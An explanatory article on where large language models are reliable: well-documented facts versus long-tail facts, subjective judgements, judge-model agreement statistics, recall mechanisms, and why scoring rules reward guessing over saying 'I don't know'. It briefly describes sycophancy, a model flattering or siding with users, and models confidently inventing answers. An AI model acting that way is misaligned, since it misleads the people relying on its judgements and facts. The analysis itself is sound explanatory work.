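# What large language models are reliable for: established facts compared with judgements, opinions and feedback

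## What separates a factual question from a judgement

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to look up facts and to get judgements, such as whether an essay is good, whether a business plan is sound, or who was in the wrong in a quarrel. The models write both kinds of answer in the same fluent prose, so readers can tell little about an answer's reliability from how it is written and more from the kind of question it answers.

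Suppose someone has written a short story about San Francisco in 1906, the year an earthquake and fire destroyed much of the city. She gives the draft to a language model and asks five questions. What date did the earthquake strike? Who was chief deputy in the county recorder's office that year? Does the draft contain errors? Is the story good? Should she leave her job to write?

### The five questions

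When the earthquake struck is a factual question. It has a single answer, 18 April 1906, which anyone can check against a record or source, and a huge number of documents give it. The deputy's name is also a matter of fact. Somebody held the post, and an old city directory may well list him. But very few documents mention him, which makes his name a long-tail fact. Models do much worse on those, for reasons related to how often a fact appears in their training text. A model with almost nothing to go on can still produce a plausible but false name and present it as fact, which researchers call a hallucination. So a model's answer isn't reliable just because the question is factual.

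A request to find errors in a story draft consists mostly of factual questions, although it sounds like a request for an opinion. If a character drives across the Golden Gate Bridge in a story set before 1937, the draft is wrong, because the bridge opened that year. If the heroine's brother dies on page two and pours coffee on page nine, the draft contradicts itself. The writer can confirm either error in a minute once the model points it out. It is much harder for her to confirm that the model has found every error, because nothing in the answer shows which ones it missed. Some cases also require judgement, since a sentence fragment or an anachronism may be deliberate.

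Whether a story is good is a subjective question because the answer depends on taste, values or how someone weighs its strengths and weaknesses, so competent people can differ. Some answers are still better than others. Magazine editors, for example, reject many drafts with little disagreement, even though they couldn't fully explain their standards.

The question about her job depends on her savings, who relies on her income, how much she dislikes the work and how she would take two years of rejection letters. None of this is in the story, so even a perfect judge of fiction could not answer the question from the draft alone.

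A forecast is a judgement when someone makes it, but events later show whether it was right. Suppose she asks whether a magazine will accept the story within a year. Competent people can disagree about that today, but in a year the answer will be a fact. The same is true of forecasts of elections, prices and experimental results. After a few hundred forecasts, anyone can work out who forecasts well, and developers can train a model against the outcomes. No comparable event settles whether the story is good. Acceptance by a magazine is evidence, but magazines also turn down good stories because an issue is full.

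### What "subjective" covers

Much of the careful thinking about subjective questions comes from researchers who pay people to label text, for instance as offensive or harmless, and have to explain why the labels disagree. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes that are often both called "subjective". An input is ambiguous when the reader lacks information. For example, a comment that contains a slur may be hateful or may be a member of the group reclaiming the word, and readers can't tell which without knowing who wrote it. An input is polyphonic, in the paper's term, when its meaning is clear but several views of it are valid. The paper's example is "I hate boomers", which everyone understands, though readers disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech at all. Both causes differ from error, where a labeller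 misread the instructions or stopped paying attention.

Ambiguous and polyphonic questions need different responses. A good adviser responds to an ambiguous question by asking for what is missing or setting out the possible readings. More facts won't produce agreement on a polyphonic question, so a good adviser lays out the perspectives and why people hold them. The question about leaving the job is both ambiguous and polyphonic. It is difficult mostly because information about the writer is missing, but two friends who knew everything about her finances could still disagree because one puts more weight on security.

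Missing information is also associated with hallucinations on factual questions. Watson, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Query?*, put 369,837 queries to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and sorted them by how often reworded versions of the same query drew a hallucination. Queries that lacked specifics had 2.38 times the odds of landing in a riskier category. Queries with a clear, retrievable answer had about a third of the odds of other queries. These are associations, since the researchers did not add the missing details to the vague queries and ask again. They also identified hallucinations with an automatic score that relied partly on another model.

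Loose wording also accounts for some disagreement. *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) distinguishes disagreement caused by underspecified criteria from disagreement that arises because the evidence has several dimensions. The question "Is the story good?" can produce both kinds. It doesn't specify whether the story should be good for a literary quarterly or for the writer's grandchildren, and specifying that would remove some of the dispute. But two readers who agree that a story has vivid sentences and a dull plot can still rank it differently, because they weigh prose and plot differently. A rubric, meaning a written list of grading criteria, deals well with loose wording, but it settles how to weigh the criteria only by imposing the weights its writer chose.

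Some judgements also depend on personal taste and history. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) places labelling tasks on a three-point scale of subjectivity. People can do the most subjective tasks only by drawing on their own background, experiences and beliefs, and their disagreements are information worth keeping. When people disagree on the least subjective tasks, someone has probably made a mistake.

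It is often hard to say whether a task is factual or a matter of judgement. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) gives the example of labelling a person's skin tone in a photograph, which sounds objective but depends on who is looking. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had three strong models classify 38 test tasks on five dimensions, including whether a task has a single correct answer or needs subjective judgement. Averaged over all five, the three models agreed only moderately. In the main experiment, twelve other models did the tasks and then rated their own answers on measures such as confidence, effort and ability. These ratings were imperfect on both kinds of task, but they were worse at identifying failures on the subjective ones.

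### What a model has to work with

Four things can feed an answer: pretraining, post-training, the text of the conversation and, in some products, a web search.

Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random. After each batch of text, the training process slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its output, so that likely continuations score higher. According to OpenAI, the finished model contains these numbers but no copies of the documents. This is a fair description of the mechanism, but models can memorise some passages. Watson and colleagues reworded their test questions partly to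 guard against this.

When a person asks a model for the date of an earthquake, the predicted answer is usually true because the training documents agree. When she asks whether her story is good, the training text contains reviews, workshop comments and polite remarks to friends, but these are about other stories and they disagree. OpenAI notes that a sentence can continue in several plausible ways and that the choice among them is partly random, so the same question can get different answers. This randomness should matter little when one continuation is much more likely than the others, and more when "promising" and "flat" are both plausible next words.

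A model that has only been pretrained is hard to converse with. OpenAI (2023) describes asking such a version of GPT-4, its main model at the time, to write a story about a princess. The model would usually extend the request ("about a princess who loves horses") instead of writing the story. Post-training, the training that follows, fixes this by rewarding some answers and discouraging others. In OpenAI's account, people write sample answers and rate the model's own, and developers use both in further training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the company also uses crowd workers to choose between answers.

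Post-training affects factual answers, but it can shape judgements more, because no record constrains them. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company trains towards, asks the model to try to represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking, and generally to avoid volunteering political opinions. A balanced answer to a moral question therefore partly reflects a company's design decision, and is only weak evidence that the arguments are evenly matched. Training on people's ratings can also bias judgements, because people tend to like answers that agree with them. This is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to praise or side with the user more than the case supports.

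The rest of the evidence comes from the conversation. Much of the evidence for the errors in the draft is in the pasted text, but for the question about the job, the model has only what the writer chooses to mention about her life, in the words she chooses.

A web search can help with facts missing from a model's training text. That text stops at some date, June 2026 for Claude Fable 5.1, and search covers what came later. Search may also find an obscure fact, such as the name of a deputy recorder, if somebody has scanned the right directory. But if the question is whether an unpublished story is good, search can find only what critics have written about other people's work.

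### Scoring answers without an answer key

Researchers can score a model on earthquake dates by counting its right answers. For its verdicts on stories, they usually have people judge the same stories and measure how closely the model's verdicts match theirs. A model that gives such verdicts is called a judge model. Researchers mainly use two statistics to measure the match.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. The common version, Pearson's r, runs from −1 to 1:

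r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Here x and y are the two raters' scores for the same item, and x̄ and ȳ are each rater's average. If an editor gives five stories 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 out of ten, and a model gives them 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7, the correlation is a perfect 1, because the model's scores are always two points lower. This doesn't matter for choosing the best story, but it could mislead a writer who is given a 4 for a story the editor would give a 6.

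Cohen's kappa catches this kind of mismatch. It measures how often two raters put an item in the same category, after allowing for the matches that chance alone would produce. Suppose the editor and the model each sort 20 stories into "publish" and "reject":

| | Model: publish | Model: reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor: publish | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Editor: reject | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

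They agree on 14 of the 20, so the observed agreement, Pₒ, is 0.70. The editor publishes half the stories and the model 60%. If they chose at random at those rates, both would say "publish" 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time and both would say "reject" 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time, so the expected agreement, Pₑ, is 0.50. Then:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

The pair's agreement is 40% of the way from chance to perfect. By a common convention, scores from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and those from 0.61 to 0.80 as substantial.

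Two raters can agree often and still have a low kappa, because kappa allows for chance agreement. If the editor and the model each accept just one of 20 weak stories, but a different one, they agree on 18 of 20, or 90%. Kappa is still slightly below zero, because they share only a tendency to reject. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar case, in which three models attached treatment labels to the same set of answers. They agreed at a high rate on one label because all three marked nearly everything "false", but kappa was low because they disagreed about which answers deserved a "true".

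The choice of statistic also changes which models pass. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on grading answers against a reference answer, a task that involves a good deal of fact. The scores from 36 models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the averaged human scores, but only 27 of those models also passed a test based on kappa.

The fair standard for a judge model's agreement with people is the human agreement level, which is how often competent people agree with one another on the same items. No judge can reach a kappa of 1, or 100% in plain percentages, if people disagree among themselves. Suppose two competent readers give different verdicts on 20% of stories. A judge can agree with only one of them on each of those stories, so its average agreement with the two cannot exceed 90%. The readers agree with each other on only 80% of stories, so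 the human agreement level is 80%.

In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a judge model decided whether chatbot responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and the people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76). The judge's real shortfall is therefore about two points, rather than the 13.3 points between its score and 100%.

The level of human agreement against which a model should be judged varies widely between tasks. Han and colleagues screened and trained their annotators and gave them a reference answer to grade against, and the annotators reached a kappa of 0.801 with one another. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) cites 0.46 for a well-known hate-speech dataset and 0.27 for a well-known emotion dataset. A judge model with a kappa of 0.46 would be as good as a person at labelling the hate speech but poor at grading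 answers against a reference.

Researchers disagree about whether models already match humans on subjective questions, and part of the dispute is over how to calculate the comparison. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that well-prompted judge models match or exceed the human level. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, show how a comparison can overstate a model's performance. Averaging several people's scores cancels out much of their individual noise, so it is easier to correlate with the average than with any one person. Five models judged 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages, and three people rated each answer. On a rubric with verifiable requirements, the models' correlation with the average of the three people was 0.519, which appears to beat the 0.474 correlation between individual people.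 When the models were also compared with one person at a time, their correlation was 0.418, or 88% of the human level.

This doesn't overturn every favourable result. According to the review, the best-known one, a 2023 test of GPT-4 by Zheng and colleagues, compared both the model and individual people with the same consensus, which is fairer. But on the two rubrics that Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, the models reached only 58% and 66% of the human level, even though they agreed with one another about as much as the people did. A second model's endorsement is thus weak evidence that people would agree. One of those rubrics covered whether an answer contained hallucinations, which sounds like a factual question, but the human raters correlated at only 0.364 on it.

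## How a model recalls a fact, and why well-known facts are safer

When a writer asks a model for the date of the San Francisco earthquake and the name of the chief deputy recorder, the model answers both from what it learned in training, unless the product runs a web search. This is called recall, and it is much safer for the date than for the name, a difference that begins in pretraining.

### From many mentions to one answer

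Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The earthquake struck San Francisco on 18 April 1906." If the model gives "1906" a low probability as the last word, training adjusts the weights to raise that probability slightly. One adjustment has little effect, but thousands of histories, geology pages and travel guides pair the earthquake with the same date in different words. Each document strengthens that pairing, while most of the particular phrasings never come up again. When someone later asks when the earthquake happened, even in words that no document used, that date is by far the most probable continuation.

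Training may adjust the model's weights for the deputy's name only once, or not at all. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews the research on such rare facts. The model uses the same weights for everything else it learns, so later updates from common material can overwrite what little it learned from a rare fact. Training also favours a good guess over no guess. A model with nothing specific to go on can reduce its average error by predicting something typical, such as "peasant" for a person born in eighteenth-century France. A plausible but false surname for the deputy would be the same kind of guess.

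A model recalls a fact more reliably when its subject and answer often appear together in the training text. San Francisco appears in a vast number of documents, but that doesn't help a model recall the deputy. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained twelve small models on Wikipedia and recorded which people, places and organisations appeared in each training step. On PopQA, which tests both popular and obscure subjects, the models answered only 7.4% of questions correctly overall, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often occurred together. They also learned facts better from text that named the subject than from text that used "the team" or "he" instead. During training, the models gained frequent facts more often than rare ones, but also lost them more often.

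A fact can be common knowledge in a trade and still be rare in the training text, because hardly anyone has put it online. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, counted medical abbreviations in large open collections of training text. "AVSS", short for "afebrile, vital signs stable", appears 10,766 times in one set of hospital discharge notes, but they estimated that only 12 documents in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte collection, use it in this sense. Of the models they tested, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) got the term right. On a separate set of abbreviations, accuracy correlated with the estimated document counts at 0.56 to 0.72, depending on the model.

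### Why facts interfere with one another

Kandpal and colleagues (2023) found that models answered questions more accurately when more training documents mentioned the relevant person, place or thing. Mallen and colleagues (2023) found that a model's memory was reliable only for popular subjects, and that other subjects required a lookup. Other researchers had shown that larger models memorise more. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) combined the effects of frequency and model size in one formula.

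They start from a shortage of room. Inside a model, each concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a space with many dimensions. A space with N dimensions has only N directions at right angles to one another, and a model has to represent far more concepts than that. The directions therefore overlap slightly, an arrangement that researchers call superposition. When the model reads out one concept, it also picks up a faint trace of the others:

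rᵢ = ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ + Σ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, summed over every other concept j

Here vᵢ is the direction for the wanted concept, and the angle brackets measure how far two directions overlap. The first term is the signal and the sum is interference. Recall succeeds when the signal clearly exceeds the interference. Two random directions in N dimensions overlap by roughly 1/√N, which is 0.1 in 100 dimensions and 0.01 in 10,000. A larger model has more dimensions and so less interference, while frequent repetition in training gives a fact a stronger signal. On this account, recalling a rare fact takes a larger model than recalling a common one.

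The formula is:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

- *Quality* is a score from 0 to 1 for how accurate and relevant the recalled material is.
- P is the number of parameters (another word for weights) in the model, in billions.
- S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research. It stands in for the amount of training text on the topic, which outsiders can't count for most models.
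- α and β set how strongly recall depends on model size and on topic coverage, and γ sets the starting level. Smith and colleagues estimated all three from their data.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

The data came from asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. References suit this test because a title, author and year either match a real publication or don't. An automated service, SourceVerify, checked the models' 8,913 references. The lead author co-founded the service, so his co-authors compared its results with human reviewers' ratings, excluding his. SourceVerify agreed with the reviewers 94.4% of the time and never passed an invented reference as real.

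Smith and colleagues fitted the formula to 16 of the models, from four families, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. It explains 60% of the variance in quality across all model-topic pairs. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic coverage adds 18 points. Within single families, the formula explains 74% to 94%, but these fits are rough because each uses only three to six models.

The fitted values are α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. Take a model with 40 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, which is about the number on rural electrification:

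1.48 × log₁₀ 40 + 0.46 × log₁₀ 10,000 − 5.19 = 2.37 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.98

The logistic function turns −0.98 into a quality of 0.27. Making the model ten times larger adds 1.48 to the sum, and choosing a topic with ten times as many works adds 0.46:

| Parameters | Works on the topic | Sum | Predicted quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 billion | 10,000 | −0.98 | 0.27 |
| 400 billion | 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
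| 40 billion | 100,000 | −0.52 | 0.37 |

A tenfold increase in model size therefore helps much more than a tenfold increase in coverage. To have the same effect, the number of works on the topic would have to grow by a factor of 10^(1.48/0.46), or about 1,650. Coverage does vary that much across the 24 topics, from 32 works on school dropout prevention in rural areas to 8.6 million on energy. For the same 400-billion-parameter model, the formula predicts a quality of 0.34 on the first and 0.86 on the second. Someone who has already chosen a model can't change its size, so how well documented her question is matters a great deal.

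Size doesn't remove the problem either. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model of known size in the test at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. The papers that Llama 3.1 recalled correctly also tended to be more highly cited for the smaller version of the model. Their median was 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters, compared with 806 for the version with 405 billion.

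The errors of the smallest models look like the typical guesses that Badhe and colleagues describe. Across 236 references, Qwen3 8B used only 62 different surnames for the first author, and "Smith" appeared under all 24 topics. Llama 3.2 1B gave nine references on political science, and eight were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different publication years. Larger models invent less, but they still sometimes cite a real paper with the wrong year or journal, which is harder to notice.

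This evidence is correlational, covers a single kind of fact and is entirely in English. Models of the same size but different training differed in quality by as much as 0.23, which neither variable in the formula can explain. Smith and colleagues also say that their data are consistent with the interference account but don't rule out other explanations.

### Stored but hard to retrieve

When a model gets a fact wrong, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but hard to recall. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with WikiProfile, a benchmark they designed to tell these cases apart. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

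One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another band, Friends Again. To test whether the model has stored this, the researchers give it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and have it continue. In a second version, they end the same passage with a question asking for the name. They count the fact as stored if the model is right more than half the time on either version. They use text this close to the original training document to give the model its best chance of reproducing the fact.

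To test recall, they take the passage away and ask four questions. Two ask for the bassist who formed Love and Money, and two ask the reverse, which band Paterson formed with three members of Friends Again. The model has to be right more than half the time on all four. The recall test runs both with and without reasoning, but the storage test always runs without it, so that the model can't work the answer out from other facts.

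The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning first.

Part of this gap comes from the scoring, because a model needs only one success out of two to pass on storage but four out of four to pass on recall. The passage may also help the model guess. Scoring can't explain the whole gap, though, because even on the direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of the facts it had stored.

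Recall failed most often for rare facts. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages with facts from the least-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a gap of 5 percentage points. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones, a gap of 21 points.

Reversed questions were also harder. Earlier researchers had found that a model trained on "A is B" often can't say what B is, and named this the reversal curse. GPT-5's recall fell from 82.9% on direct questions to 74% on reversed ones. But when the researchers offered four answers to choose from, the reversed questions were no harder, and nine of the 13 models did better on them. The models had evidently learned the link in both directions and had trouble only when they had to produce the answer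 unaided. The question about the deputy recorder is harder for the same reason. It gives the post and asks for the name, whereas city directories of the period list people by surname, with the occupation after it.

Simply rewording a question made no measurable difference. The researchers ran 104 comparisons between formal and conversational phrasings and found no significant effect.

### How reasoning helps with simple facts

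Many recent models write intermediate text, which developers call reasoning or thinking, before they answer. The benefit for a long calculation is easy to understand, but it is less obvious why this should help a model recall a bassist's name, since there is nothing to work out.

Reasoning before answering helps models recall facts, mostly ones they have already stored. In Calderon and colleagues' test, models trained to reason recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning also helped most where recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 points and of popular facts by 11, and it cut GPT-5's disadvantage on reversed questions from 9 points to 2. Even with reasoning, the strongest models could not recall 11–12% of the facts. Instructing a model to think first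 may not be enough. The smaller Gemma 3 models, which had not been specially trained to reason, became more likely to give at least one right answer in eight attempts when instructed to think first, but they also became less consistent.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the cause through experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025. In one experiment, they replaced the model's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This filler contains no information, yet accuracy rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Each extra word gives the model another round of computation before it answers, and recalling some facts seems to require it. Very long filler made the results worse again. Filler also never fully matched real reasoning when the researchers counted whether any of up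 to 100 attempts was right.

The remaining benefit comes from related facts, because recalling one apparently makes others easier to recall. Without reasoning, the model wrongly named Jitari Malla as the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly reached Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and supplied the list themselves, leaving out the statement that gave the answer, and the model was right again. When they supplied filler of the same length instead, it wrongly named the seventh king.

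The method has a weakness, because the model produces the helpful facts itself and some of them are false. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On the harder set of questions, the final answer was right 41.4% of the time when every checked fact was true and 26.4% when at least one was false. On the easier set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Difficult questions produce more errors in both the facts and the final answer, which inflates these gaps, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. A reader who notices a false fact in the reasoning therefore has reason to trust the answer less.

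### Too little capacity, or too little access?

These two lines of research suggest different remedies. If rare facts are lost to interference, models need to be larger or to look such facts up. If models have already stored most facts, developers should work on improving recall. Calderon and colleagues favour the second view and have some evidence that larger models alone won't be enough. As the Gemma 3 models grew from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, the share of facts they had failed to store fell from 85% to 23%. But the share they had stored and could not recall grew, and peaked at 40% without reasoning.

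The two findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because the two teams measured different things. Smith and colleagues scored only the models' output, so their formula doesn't distinguish a reference that a model had stored but couldn't produce from one it had never learned. They also asked about much more obscure material. Developers tend to give Wikipedia a prominent place in training, and other sites copy it widely. The details of a paper on rural school dropout or a county official of 1906 don't have these advantages. The 95–98% figure applies to Wikipedia facts, and there is little reason to expect anything close to it for the contents of an old directory.

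The two accounts may describe the same mechanism. A rare fact could leave a signal too weak to stand out from the interference when the model is given only a bare question, but strong enough when a hundred words of matching text support the same answer. This would explain why rare facts pass the storage test but fail the recall test, and why related facts help. Neither team tested this directly.

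It would also change how to read the 2023 work by Kandpal's and Mallen's teams, which found that models fail on rare facts. Many researchers took this to mean that the models had not stored those facts. Calderon and colleagues argue that today's strongest models often store them but can't access them. The older reading was probably right in many cases for the smaller models of 2023, since small models in WikiProfile still store far fewer rare facts than popular ones.

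The evidence on whether reasoning improves recall is mixed. Smith and colleagues asked three Qwen3 models for lists of ten full references, with and without reasoning. With reasoning, the smallest model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.11, but the two larger models' scores fell from 0.23 to 0.17 and from 0.29 to 0.21. Gekhman and colleagues found that the largest of the three, Qwen3 32B, did better with reasoning on short factual questions. The tasks and sampling settings differed, so we can't conclude much from the contrast, but it is a reason not to assume that reasoning improves every kind of recall.

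### Falsehoods that many documents repeat

Repetition strengthens a false statement in the same way as a true one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tests whether training tends to favour the truth when both are equally common. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on text in which each mathematical problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured how much probability each model gave to the correct solution, compared with all the wrong ones that could have appeared. A model that only copied the frequencies would score 50%.

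When the errors were random, the largest of his four main models, with 86 million parameters, favoured the correct solution 59% of the time. The three smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, no model preferred the truth, and the largest scored 48.8%. The result isn't universal, because the truth did slightly better against another false rule that was built differently. These are also tiny models doing school mathematics. Still, common misconceptions resemble the consistent errors more than the random ones. People who misremember a date give many different wrong dates, but nearly everyone who believes that we use only a fraction of our brains says 10%.

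More training doesn't reliably fix this. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which models first saw obviously true and obviously false claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan". They then had to classify popular misconceptions and surprising truths, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. A model that judges claims by whether they sound true does badly on this test. Performance swung back and forth during pretraining instead of improving steadily.

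In real training text, the balance between support and rebuttal seems to matter more than the number of false documents. Jia and colleagues estimated that Dolma contains about 46,000 documents that link vaccines to autism, but these are only 31% of the documents that take a side. The supporting share was 61% for the claim that fluoridated water raises cancer risk and 66% for the claim that magnet therapy works for arthritis. Three models trained on open collections failed to deny either claim. The study covers only twelve claims and fairly small, older models, but the pattern fits the earthquake's date, which hardly any document contradicts.

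The wording of a question can also lead a model to state a falsehood. When Jia and colleagues asked whether there was any evidence for a claim, general-purpose models supported it in 10% of their answers. When they asked *how* the supposed effect works, which takes the claim for granted, the share rose to 31%.

Evidence on how models compare with people is mixed. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) tested four models on 50 popular myths about psychology. The models marked between 8% and 24% of them as true, compared with 51% and 63% for people in an earlier survey. The myths come from a well-known book that debunks them, and the training text may well contain many rebuttals. The models had evidently learned both the myths and the rebuttals. Llama 3.3 accepted 65% of the myths when the question followed a model-written passage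 defending the myth, and none when it followed a passage refuting it.

*When Machines Get It Wrong* (Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel, 2026) reports the opposite for autism. On a list of myths and facts, three models from May 2025 had an error rate of 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for 178 people in Spain. This comparison deserves little weight, because the study scored people and models differently. It counted a person as wrong only for clearly taking the wrong side of a myth, but it scored models by their percentage of agreement, so a model could lose points for mild doubt where a person would not. Its results for each statement also imply an error rate of about 24% for people, not 36.2%. More plausibly, the paper also found that the models did well on claims that the medical literature plainly rejects, such as that screens cause autism, and worse on claims about empathy and social life,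 where older writing often presents autism as a deficit.

Asking a model directly about a falsehood may not show how far the falsehood has spread in the model. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on false documents, then tested them with direct questions and with a game that depended on the same facts. For some facts, the models answered the direct question correctly but still leaned towards the false answer in the game. Another experiment used misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The trained models still asserted that police had arrested people for arson, even when they no longer repeated the posts' inflated number.

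## Whether a model says when it does not know

When a model can't recall the deputy recorder's name, its only safe answer is "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. That answer prompts the writer to check the city directory, whereas a plausible false name may end up in her story. Models differ greatly in how often they abstain, and those that recall the most facts don't always abstain when they should.

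### Why guessing pays

Models sometimes guess even when they are allowed to abstain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Differing answers suggest that a model is guessing, since a model that has learned a date well will usually repeat it.

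Guessing begins in pretraining, which favours a typical answer over no answer. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower limit on the resulting errors. They use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing only once in a sample is a good estimate of how much the sample is missing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof applies to facts that follow no pattern, and it assumes that the model is well calibrated, as pretrained models often are. This roughly means that answers the model gives a 70% probability are right about 70% of the time.

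Hallucination isn't inevitable. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know", would never hallucinate. Post-training could teach a language model to abstain in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to because of how tests are scored. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention.

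Suppose a model has a 30% chance of naming the deputy correctly. Under that scoring, a guess earns 0.3 points on average and an abstention earns none, so guessing is better however slim the chance. If a wrong answer costs k points, a guess with probability p of being right earns on average:

expected score = p − k(1 − p)

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Average score for a 30% guess | Score for "I don't know" | Guessing pays above |
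|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0% |
| 1/3 | 0.07 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −1.80 | 0 | 75% |
| 9 | −6.00 | 0 | 90% |

Test designers who want answers only above a confidence of t should therefore deduct t/(1 − t) points for an error. Kalai and colleagues propose stating both the threshold and the deduction in the question, so that a model has the information it needs to decide. (They give the deduction for a 75% threshold as 2 points, but their formula gives 3.)

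"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular tests. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and on the tenth, saying so could score below a fair answer that contained a false statement. On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. This follows from the scoring, but the paper's explanation of why hallucinations persist also depends on developers training and choosing models for high scores on these tests. That is plausible, since companies advertise the scores, but the paper doesn't test it by training a model under different scoring.

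### How much depends on the instructions

Adding a sentence or two to a question can almost stop models from declining to answer. SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google researchers compiled by correcting and rebalancing an earlier OpenAI test. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* reports that when Epoch, a research group, gave models only the questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026, Epoch added a short instruction telling models that this was a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%.

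In most of these abstentions, then, the model had a possible answer but withheld it because of a threshold for answering, which developers set in training and users can shift. Epoch wanted to compare how much models know, and abstentions make that harder. Its headline figure is now the share of questions answered correctly, which doesn't penalise guessing.

Google's official score for the same questions penalises errors only mildly. It is the harmonic mean (an average that stays close to the lower of two numbers) of the model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted. A guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model that scores 0.5 therefore gains from any guess with more than a 25% chance of being right, including the 30% guess about the deputy.

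Telling models to answer only when they are confident can probably push them in the other direction. This instruction is harder to follow well, because the model has to decline the particular questions it would get wrong.

### A test that deducts points for errors

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested whether models admit when they do not know an answer in *AA-Omniscience*. The test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities. Models had to answer from memory, without web search, and the researchers told them that abstaining was better than a wrong answer.

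One question asks for the heat content of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. A grading model marks "25" as partly right and "28.0" as wrong, and it counts a statement of uncertainty as an abstention. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of right, partly right, wrong and abstained answers, the three main measures are:

- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
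- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

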